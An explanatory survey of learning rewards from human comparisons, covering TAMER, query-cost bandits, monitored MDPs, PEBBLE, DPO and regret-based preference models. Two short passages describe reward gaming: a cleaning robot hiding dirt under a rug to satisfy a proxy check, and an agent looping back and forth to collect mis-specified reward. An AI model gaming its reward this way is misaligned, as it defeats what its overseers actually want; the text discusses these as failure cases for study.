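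Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted agents to learn from judgements that one thing is better than another, instead of from numerical rewards. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem of choosing such rewards with the example of medical treatment, where someone would have to assign a number to a patient's death. The number is rather arbitrary, and it is hard to tell how it affects the policy the agent learns. The agent in Fürnkranz and colleagues' method learns to rank the possible actions in each state.

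*Programming by Feedback* also allows for mistakes by the trainer. It assumes that people always choose correctly when the difference between two behaviours is above some threshold. Below it, they become less reliable as the difference shrinks, and choose at random when there is none. The 2017 method adds a fixed chance of error even for obvious choices. With the 2014 program, the humanoid robot Nao learned to reach a position such as a raised hand after 10 answers in a version with 13 states, and after 24 answers in a version with 20.

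In a grid simulation, the simulated trainer made more mistakes when the program underestimated the trainer's competence. The program gave less weight to the trainer's answers and so learned more slowly. It kept showing poor attempts that were hard to tell apart, and the trainer often chose the wrong one.

All these methods worked with small tasks or hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks that could learn a reward from raw screen images, and applied the method to robots with dozens of joint positions and speeds to control. They also collected comparisons from people without expertise in the tasks. They needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged clips of a second or two instead of whole attempts.

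### How the method differs from TAMER

TAMER also learns a model of human judgement, but it uses the model in a different way:

| | TAMER | Comparisons (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| What the trainer judges | the agent's latest actions, as good or bad | which of two clips is better |
| When | live, usually within seconds of the action | later, from recordings |
| How often | whenever the trainer wants to comment | whenever the program sends a query |
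| Who looks ahead | the trainer | mainly the agent |
| What the agent maximises | the next predicted signal | the sum of predicted rewards over time |

Because the program chooses when to ask, the agent does not have to interpret the trainer's silence. A trainer with no clear opinion can call a tie or answer "can't tell". Rising standards should also cause less trouble, because a trainer who has become stricter may stop praising a mediocre move but can still say it is better than a bad one.

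The biggest difference is that the agent looks ahead, rather than the human. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before it runs out of air. A TAMER trainer would have to criticise the agent for staying down too long while there was still time to surface. The contractors only had to prefer clips in which the submarine didn't run out of air, and the agent could learn from experience which earlier actions led to that outcome. The agent's discount factor was 0.99, so a reward ten seconds later still counted for about 22% of its value.

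In practice, the reward model does some of this work. OpenAI found that the predicted rewards reflected the value of oxygen in Seaquest and rose before points were scored in Pong and Breakout. The trainers in Enduro also rewarded progress before the agent had overtaken any cars.

An agent that has to predict the later effects of its actions itself needs a great deal of practice. Warnell and colleagues point out that the 2017 method requires a simulator and around 10 million steps while the person is giving feedback, which calls for powerful computers. Deep TAMER learned to bowl from 15 minutes of live play on an ordinary laptop. A robot without a good simulator can't easily gather millions of steps, so it benefits from a trainer whose foresight reduces the practice it needs. But Bowling is a much simpler task than a backflip, since the actions that matter come a few seconds before the result.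 The two studies share no task and neither tested the other's method, so they don't show which method learns more from an hour of a trainer's time.

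## How little human feedback is enough?

Christiano and colleagues saw little point in asking for fewer comparisons in Atari, because people can judge clips quickly and easily. Other tasks take far longer to judge. A robot's user might have to inspect an office for hours to say how well the robot has cleaned it, and nobody can do that after each of several thousand attempts.

Christiano described this problem in an informal 2016 essay and called it semi-supervised reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano wrote with Amodei, Olah and others, develops the idea and uses the office robot as its example. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at the task) or time steps, but it is evaluated on all of them.

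### Scores for a few attempts

The simplest approach is to ignore the episodes without a score and learn from the rest. If the trainer scores one episode in a hundred, the agent may need about a hundred times as many episodes as usual. A good semi-supervised agent should learn almost as quickly and reliably as if it had seen every score. Its efficiency therefore depends on both the number of requests for feedback and the total training time.

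The agent can still learn from unscored episodes how the world responds to its actions. It can also train a reward model on the scored episodes and use it to estimate the missing scores, much as the 2017 method does with comparisons. Depending on the version of the problem, either chance decides which episodes get a score or the agent chooses when to ask for one. For example, an Atari agent might ask how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up, and work out much of the scoring from the answers to a handful of such questions.

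Suppose that judging an attempt costs ten times as much as running it. Training then costs 11 times as much as the attempts alone if a trainer judges every attempt, but only 1.1 times as much if the trainer judges one in a hundred. Without such savings, developers may have to replace human judgment with a cheaper signal such as "no visible dirt", which a cleaning robot can satisfy by hiding the mess under a rug.

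A semi-supervised agent can also use signals that are easier to get than the real score, but it has to learn when they predict that score. It might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed inspection, and that visible dirt is a guide that is even easier to get. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, such an agent would have a reason to be open about what it does. Hiding the mess under a rug would make the easier signals worse at predicting the real score, so the agent would avoid it. This argument is not backed by an experiment, and it assumes that a detailed inspection would include looking under the rug.

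### Paying to see a reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016), Krueger, Evans and colleagues study an agent that earns a reward at every step but sees it only if it incurs a query cost, c. The agent tries to maximise its total reward minus its total query costs.

The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between several options with unknown average payouts. When each request for feedback reduces the agent's total reward, the best plan is to request feedback for some number of rounds and then never again. If the agent doesn't request it in one round, it knows no more in the next and has fewer rounds left to use anything it might learn.

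The penalty for each observation also makes the problem harder in the long run. In an ordinary bandit problem, two options with nearly equal rewards are difficult to tell apart, but the agent loses little by trying the worse one. Here, the agent loses c with each observation, however small the difference between the options. The worst-case loss over n rounds, compared with always choosing the best option, therefore grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For a million rounds, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and n^(1/2) is 1,000.

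Krueger and colleagues suggest a rule for when to stop. The agent estimates m, the number of looks in a row that it might take to change its mind about which option is best. It pays only if:

c × m < α × (expected loss from committing to the current favourite now)

The setting α controls how readily the agent asks for feedback. Suppose c is 2, m is 30 and α is 1, so changing its mind would cost 60. If committing now would lose an average of 0.01 per round for 10,000 rounds, the expected loss is 100 and the agent keeps paying. With 5,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 50 and it stops. An agent that considered only the value of seeing the next payout would usually stop too early, because a single payout rarely changes its mind.

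In tasks with several steps, some rewards are not worth knowing. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so the reward for being there can't affect any choice. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a "long-Y" task, a corridor that forks at the end, where the agent should ask only about the rewards at the two ends. It also describes a task with an early fork, where every later reward affects which branch is better, so the agent should ask everywhere.

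### When nobody can show the reward

Sometimes the agent has no way to see its reward. Researchers study this with monitored Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. The monitored version adds a monitor, such as a sensor or a human supervisor, that determines whether the agent sees its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves, after which the agent sees no rewards but still has the same task.

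An unseen reward is different from a reward of zero. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away. It sees a coin's value only if it has pressed a button, and it receives a penalty while the button is on. Many agents explore by assuming that an option is good until they find out otherwise. Such an agent values both coins equally and takes the nearer one. Because it doesn't see the reward, it never learns that the large coin is worth more. To learn the best policy, it first has to press the button, which looks like a waste because of the penalty.

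An optimistic agent will keep trying forever to see a reward that can never become visible. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm first tries hard to see every reward, then assumes the worst about those it has never seen. In their example, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. After enough attempts, it assumes the snake and rules out going left, even if the treasure is there.

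Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first limit on how much experience an agent needs in such tasks, and their algorithm learned faster than earlier ones in more than 48 tests. No algorithm can help if the agent never sees any reward, a case that *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls hopeless.

The theory also assumes that the monitor either shows the true reward or shows nothing. But human trainers can give wrong scores, and their silence may mean something.

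### At most one bit per answer

A comparison with two possible answers gives at most one bit of information, which is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a program knows that the trainer's wishes match one of 1,024 equally likely reward functions. If the answer to each comparison rules out half of the remaining reward functions, ten correct answers will identify the right one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With about a million reward functions, the program would need 20 correct answers.

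Most answers carry less than a bit, because the program can partly predict them. If it expects the trainer to choose the first clip with probability p, the answer carries this much information on average:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

A trainer's choice between two clips carries 1 bit of information if the program predicts a 50% chance that the trainer will pick a given clip, 0.84 bits if it predicts 73%, and 0.08 bits if it predicts 99%. Mistakes reduce this further. If the trainer picks the wrong clip 10% of the time at random, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so the program needs about 19 answers to get the information that ten error-free answers could provide.

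Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a person giving comparisons supplies only a few hundred bits an hour.

The trainer provides so little information that the agent must get most of what it needs from its own practice, earlier data or a designer who has already picked out the features that matter. An agent can learn from fewer answers if its questions are better chosen or it starts with more information.

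### Choosing the question

The 2017 program prioritized pairs of clips on which its three networks disagreed, but in some tasks random pairs worked better. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same method on Atari games and went back to random pairs, because selecting by disagreement brought no improvement and slowed updates to the reward model.

One likely reason is that the networks can disagree about clips that don't matter, such as strange behaviour the agent will soon abandon. Three networks also give only a rough estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) note in *PEBBLE* that the ideal question is the one whose answer would improve the agent most. But finding it would require predicting how the agent would behave after every possible answer, which takes far too much computation.

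A different rule picks pairs for which the predicted answer is closest to 50–50. However, a prediction of 50% can mean either that the program doesn't know which clip is better or that the clips are equally good:

| | Three networks' predictions that the trainer will choose the first clip | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 0.35 bits |
| Pair B | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |

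For pair B, all the networks expect the trainer to choose more or less at random, so the answer won't show which network is right. For pair A, it will. The last column comes from this formula:

expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

For pair A, that is 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 0.47) ÷ 3, or 0.35.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use this measure in *Asking Smarter Questions* to teach a robot arm to carry things across a cluttered table. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a laptop or to a person, and the program applies the formula to a large sample of possible weights instead of to three networks. The robot starts with ten demonstrations in which the demonstrator neglected one or two features. A standard program would draw the wrong conclusion about these features from the demonstrations and waste its first questions correcting it.

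Merker and colleagues' program first works out which features the demonstrator probably neglected and discards what it had learned about them. It also uses a language model to judge which objects are irrelevant, and sets their weights near zero. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about those. In simulation, this raised the reward of the robot's chosen movements by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting.

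*OPRIDE* (2026) selects questions from a fixed dataset of recorded attempts by looking at differences in value between them. It needs significantly fewer questions than earlier methods on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. Older optimisation methods select questions carefully but cope badly with large problems. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) aims to combine their question selection with reward learning that can handle such problems.

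An agent can also learn from less feedback by asking only when it needs help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) tests a program that asks for feedback only when learning stalls or gets worse. A simulated arm trained this way picked up a cube almost every time, as it did with constant feedback, but used about half as much feedback.

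### Practising before the first question

A beginner's clips are poor material for questions. An untrained robot twitches on the floor in both clips, so the trainer has little to choose between. PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues' algorithm, therefore lets the agent practise alone for 10,000 steps first. During this time, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among all states visited)

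The agent moves about in more varied ways as a result, and the trainer's first answers are more useful.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The learning algorithms in the 2017 study learn from each new batch of experience and then discard it. PEBBLE stores every step and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs less new experience. But the stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each change. Suppose the robot briefly stood up early in training and the first reward model gave that step a reward of 0.1. If later comparisons teach the model that standing is good, the same step might now get 0.8, and the agent can learn from it without standing up again.

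With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE agents did as well on three simulated walking and running tasks as agents that used the same learning algorithm with the environment reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, but even with 2,100 comparisons it didn't match that algorithm trained on the environment reward. On six robot arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched its counterpart trained on the environment reward.

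For a four-legged robot, asking about pairs with high disagreement or predictions near 50% worked better than asking about random pairs, but it brought no gain in the two easier tasks. A program answered all these comparisons without mistakes.

The researchers then acted as trainers themselves. They used 50 comparisons to teach one simulated robot to swing a pole, 50 to teach another to do a backflip, and 200 to teach a third to wave a front leg. Each behaviour took at most an hour of their time. A 2017 study had used 900 comparisons to teach a backflip, but neither study measured how good its backflips were, and both relied on trainers who understood the algorithm.

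The number of comparisons can also leave out other data that a method depends on. *UBP2* (2026) lists several methods that save feedback by starting with a reward model trained on similar tasks, a set of recorded behaviour or a ready-made model of how the environment works. Somebody had to collect the data for these. UBP2 starts with none of them, so its feedback counts are easier to interpret.

### Showing first, comparing later

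Ibarz and colleagues started with human demonstrations instead. Their agent first learns to imitate an expert's play in an Atari game, then continues as in the 2017 method. In some experiments, the program also generated extra comparisons without asking the trainer. It paired each of the first clips selected for the trainer with a random clip of the expert and recorded the expert's as better, so 500 two-clip questions produced another 1,000 comparisons.

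The demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents made no progress with comparisons alone, because random play never produced a clip worth preferring. In *Qbert*, an agent trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

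A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single playthrough, was enough to improve performance significantly. But demonstrations made the agent worse at Enduro, where the expert played rather badly. About 1,000 comparisons let the agent beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

### Sorting clips into groups

A trainer can also judge many clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges the agent's clips in a branching chart, with similar behaviour on neighbouring branches. The trainer picks two groups, moves clips between them if necessary, and says which group is better. The program suggests groups to compare, but the trainer can ignore its suggestions.

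If one group contains five clips and the other six, a single decision can produce up to 30 pairs. These pairs carry less information than 30 separate answers, because sorting 11 clips into two groups gives at most 11 bits. That is still a lot for one decision, as long as every clip belongs in its group.

In simulations of six robot tasks, where the answers were also simulated, agents trained this way earned 69.34% more reward than agents trained with ordinary pairs. In a separate evaluation, experts using the new screen gave 86.7% more preferences than those using pairs.

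### Letting a machine answer

A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, can replace the human trainer in a control task. The program sends it a description of the goal and pictures of two outcomes, then records its choice as if a person had made it. Collecting these answers takes little human time, so it hardly matters that each provides at most one bit of information. However, the answers depend on how the model interprets the task, so a user who wants something unusual still has to describe it.

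The largest recent claim about saving labels also relies on answers from a machine rather than people. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about nine billion parameters to write responses that people would prefer. In their baseline, the program collects all its comparisons from the untrained model's responses, then trains a reward model and finally the language model. Their new method updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so later comparisons are between responses from an improved model. The program chooses which responses to compare using an ensemble's estimate of how uncertain the reward model is.

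They also added a small positive number to every training signal. Without this "affirmative nudge", the language model's performance collapsed after some number of updates.

The new method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the baseline's performance with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with the baseline, a thousandfold saving.

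The answers came from a larger AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers had trained on real human feedback. It scored each response and chose between them with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes. The same simulator judged the final results. A tenfold saving under these conditions is impressive, but people's choices may not follow the formula as closely.

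The saving also doesn't show how much the choice of questions contributed, because the new method differs from the baseline in several ways at once. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested question selection by itself, using smaller language models (up to seven billion parameters). All the models updated as new comparisons came in, and only the way of choosing pairs differed. AI judges supplied the answers. Selected pairs gave no consistent advantage over random ones, and each round of selecting and learning took about 20 times as long.

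Oh and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned so much from their original training that almost any pair of responses was useful. Their selection rule may also explain part of the result. It first picks the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs that the model already rates as most different. By the arithmetic above, the answers to those pairs should be the easiest to predict and so carry the least information. The test is therefore not evidence against methods that choose pairs by expected information.

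Selection did have one benefit. Training the weakest model on random pairs to make it less harmful sometimes caused its general abilities to collapse, with an average drop of 9.55 percentage points under one of the judges, whereas training it on selected pairs left them about the same.

### What changes when people answer

Few of the most economical results involve ordinary people:

| Study | Task | Comparisons | Who answered |
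|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | three simulated walking and running tasks | 1,400 | a program |
| Lee and colleagues | backflip | 50 | the researchers |
| Ibarz and colleagues | nine Atari games, after demonstrations | about 1,100 to 6,800 | a program, and contractors in some runs |
| Merker and colleagues | carrying a cup of coffee | 10 | 12 volunteers |
| Asghari and colleagues | writing responses | under 20,000 | an AI model |

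Ibarz and colleagues' contractors did about as well as the program in most games. They did better only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Random mistakes explain part of the worse results, especially in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a few wrong answers do a lot of damage. The contractors also tried to help the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, even if it hadn't achieved anything yet. The reward model learned to reward those movements themselves, and the agent got stuck repeating them.

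The same habit of rewarding progress helped in Enduro in 2017. Simulated trainers that answer according to the score never reward progress in this way, so tests with them can't show whether the habit will help or hurt.

People also can't attend to everything at once. In Merker and colleagues' study, 12 people compared movements of a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. In half the conditions, the robot told them which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. After ten comparisons, the robot had learned significantly more when it gave this explanation, and also when it chose its questions with the improved method. Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it could identify them itself.

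In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but the results got worse with more questions because the answers no longer contained any information about how to balance that feature against the others. One volunteer noticed the same problem and wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. The explanations made the questions easier to answer, but the volunteers didn't significantly prefer having them.

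Merker and colleagues also compared these volunteers' workload with that of 12 people in an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Answering comparisons was much less physically demanding, with an average rating of 3.8 against 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding physical effort narrowed the gap to 20.1 against 22.7.

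## What do people's comparisons measure?

People's choices between clips can't depend only on the sum of the rewards in each clip. Most reward models are built on the assumption that they do, and a simulated trainer usually picks the clip with more environment reward. Suppose a robot is five squares from its goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. In one three-step clip it walks towards the goal, and in another it walks away. Both clips add up to −3, so the summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, yet nearly everyone would choose the first.

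Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the scrape is penalised, but the second shows better driving.

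### The regret formula

The summed-reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula from the 2017 method. The regret model keeps the formula but replaces each clip's sum of rewards with minus its regret, so the probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

P₁ = exp(−regret₁) ÷ (exp(−regret₁) + exp(−regret₂))

If actions always have the same result, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end))

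Here R is the sum of the rewards in the clip, and V\* is the return the agent would get from a state if it behaved as well as possible from then on. For the robot, V\* is minus the number of squares to the goal:

| Clip | Sum of rewards | V\* at the start | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −3 | −5 | −8 | 6 |

With a difference of 6, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 99.8% of the time.

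When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret measures only the quality of the decisions. At each step, it adds the difference between the value of the best action and the value of the action taken. Buying a lottery ticket therefore has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins, while the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the clip with the winning ticket.

This difference is the negative of the advantage under the best policy. Because the best policy is fixed, a clip's regret stays the same throughout training, unlike the advantage in COACH, which depends on the agent's current policy.

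### Which model reveals the reward?

Knox and colleagues also showed that if people choose by regret, a program could recover the trainer's goals from an unlimited number of comparisons of every possible pair of clips. Every clip of perfect behaviour has a regret of 0, and every other clip has more, so the top-ranked clips show all the best actions in every state. Any reward function that explains the choices must therefore lead to the same best policies as the trainer's own.

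If people choose by summed reward, the comparisons can leave the best policy open in three cases.

The first involves trainers who never make mistakes. Suppose the agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. But a trainer who compares total rewards will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Mistakes would help, because their frequency shows how far apart two rewards are. A trainer who judges by regret would rank both the winning and losing gambles above playing safe if the prize was 11, and below it if the prize was 9.

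The second case is a task that can end early or late. Whether the agent heads for the goal or avoids it may then depend on the constant that comparisons can't determine.

In the third case, each clip is a single step, so the choices contain no information about the discount factor, which measures how much the trainer cares about later rewards.

These are results about what perfect data would contain. They don't show that people follow either model.

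### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, and some squares held a coin that added $1 or a roadblock that subtracted $1. They designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would usually find it hard to work out the best route, which makes it a fairly demanding test of the regret model.

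Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these comparisons better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. It typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The advantage is small, and both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

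A separate test supports the regret model more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (the rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups tested).

Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the comparisons. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than random moves.

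### Guessing what happens after the clip

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is hard for a beginner. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) instead assumes that people choose between clips by adding the rewards in each clip to the rewards they expect to follow, even if those expectations are wrong. The paper shows that an agent can still infer people's goals from these choices, whatever their beliefs.

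Those may include beliefs about what the agent can do. A clip that ends with a robot at the edge of a narrow bridge looks promising only to someone who thinks the robot can cross. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's preferences changed when the researchers primed them with different beliefs about the agent's abilities. The model in *SP3O* falls between the two older ones. It includes the value of the last state and action in a clip, but doesn't assume that the trainer can estimate the advantage of every step.

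### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the 2017 method works so well even if people judge by regret. The summed-reward and regret models both add up one number per step and compare the totals. A program that fits the summed-reward model to choices based on regret therefore learns numbers that approximate optimal advantages, although it treats them as rewards.

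In the robot example, each step has a true reward of −1. The program would instead learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that maximises the sum of these numbers still walks to the goal, because the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less. The discount factor no longer matters, since the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

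The learned numbers can be easier to learn from than the true reward. They equal the true reward plus a potential-based bonus of the kind Ng and colleagues proved safe, with V\* as the potential. For a step towards the goal, the reward is −1 and the bonus is −4 − (−5) = 1, so the learned number is 0. In tests on 100 small tasks, Q-learning agents learned faster from these numbers than from the true reward.

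The trouble comes from errors in the learned numbers, especially the constant that comparisons can't determine. Suppose the program adds 1.5 to every step. A step towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so the robot gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and never needs to reach the goal. This loop is a positive circuit, even though the trainer never praised anything. If every loop scores below 0, the agent is instead biased towards ending the task, even when it should carry on.

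Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs, each comparing an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the action with the highest number, as TAMER does. The constant doesn't affect the second agent, because adding 1.5 to every action's number doesn't change which is highest. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task should end. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible.

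One remedy is to let clips continue after the task ends, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This brought the highest number in each state closer to 0 but left some error. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing the endings from their tasks.

### Learning a policy without a reward model

If comparisons already show which actions are best, the program may not need a reward model at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, train the policy directly on the comparisons. They use a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. In this version, the optimal advantage has a simple relation to the best policy:

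optimal advantage of an action = α × log(probability that the best policy takes it)

The setting α controls the size of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues substitute the right-hand side into the regret model, so the resulting formula contains only the probabilities the policy gives to the actions in the two clips.

With α at 1 and no discounting, this reduces to multiplying the probabilities of the actions in each clip. Suppose the policy gives each of the three actions in the first clip a probability of 0.6 and each action in the second 0.4. The products are 0.216 and 0.064, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 0.216 ÷ (0.216 + 0.064), or 77%. If the person chooses the first clip, training makes its actions more likely and the second clip's actions less likely. The unknown constant also disappears, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up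 to 1.

Many policies can still fit a limited set of comparisons, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip slightly less weight, which tends to keep the policy close to actions in the data.

They tested the method on six simulated robot arm tasks, using a program that chose between clips by regret. When each clip appeared in only one comparison and the robot received exact positions, the method beat a standard approach with a reward model on five tasks. With camera images, the two performed about equally on most tasks, but the new method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and needed less than a quarter of the parameters.

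The evidence from human choices is weaker. Trained on 100 or 500 comparisons from an earlier study, the method beat two competitors on one walking or hopping task (109 points against 89 and 87) but lost to both on another (48 against 72 and 77). Hejna and colleagues suggest that the choices for the second task didn't follow regret, because one person made them using rules planned in advance.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) applies a similar idea to language models, where the trainer compares two responses to the same prompt. The usual goal is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the original model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the best policy for this goal is:

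new probability = original probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

The setting β controls how strongly the goal discourages drift, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ original probability) + β × log Z

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The program can then adjust the language model until the model's probabilities fit people's choices. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled one response's probability and halved the other's. The implied rewards differ by 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response is 67%.

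Hejna and colleagues show that this method is a special case of theirs, in which both clips are one step long and start from the same state. *From r to Q∗* (2024) extends the derivation to the individual tokens, or pieces of words, in a response. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead puts regret into the formula explicitly, on the grounds that people compare a response with a better one they can imagine.

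An agent without a reward model, however, has only a policy for the situation it trained in. If someone blocks the road to the goal, a reward of −1 per step still describes the task, but a preference for walking straight ahead may be useless.

### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to bring people's answers closer to the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, taught them to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which one reflected "better decision-making".

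The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's choices, first in a control group and then in a group the researchers had tried to influence:

| Method | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
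| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. This left less room to push people towards regret, and changing the question didn't push them towards it. The statistical tests treated choices as independent even though each person made about 50, so they probably make the smaller effects look more certain than they are.

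The teaching also pushed people strongly toward summed reward. They learned to calculate it and then had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which is closer to reporting a sum than a preference.

In most of the experiments, the influenced answers produced better reward functions. An exception was the group that learned to calculate summed reward and stayed in the same game. Their answers fitted the model well, but few of their clips reached an ending, so the comparisons couldn't determine the unknown constant. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 computer-labelled comparisons that included endings.

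One obvious objection is that this fits the person to the algorithm, when the algorithm is supposed to learn from the person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. Their experiments can't fully test this claim, because the researchers assigned the goals by telling every participant what each event was worth. A person teaching a household robot might leave out something they care about if they were told to consider only immediate outcomes.

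People's opinions suggest that the objection applies more strongly to summed reward. On a scale where 7 meant "always agreed", people who had learned to judge by summed reward gave that rule an average of 4.2, while those who had learned regret gave theirs 6.3. But regret was harder to use. In the experiment with two games, people who had learned it had more trouble concentrating and rated themselves worse at the calculation.

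It is also hard to avoid influencing people. The 2017 contractors were told to consider only what they saw in each clip, which is close to being told to use summed reward. But in Enduro they still rewarded progress, as the regret model would predict.

### Noise, disagreement and "can't tell"

Both models allow for mistakes, which are more likely when two clips are close. Kompatscher and colleagues describe the same idea as a random error in a person's estimate of each clip, and the size of the error depends on the person.

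A program can't distinguish a careless trainer from one who sees little difference between the clips. If two clips' reward sums differ by 1, the formula gives people a 73% chance of choosing the better clip. A trainer who is twice as noisy will choose it only 62% of the time, and the program will estimate a difference of 0.5. This does little harm with one trainer, since halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But if a careful person judges the clips about speed and a careless one judges those about safety, the reward model will give safety too little weight.

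Comparisons also don't distinguish disagreement from mild preference. If 73 out of 100 people firmly prefer one clip and 27 firmly prefer the other, the program learns the same difference between the clips as it would from 100 people who all mildly prefer the first. An agent trained on the result follows the majority and has no record that a minority disagreed.

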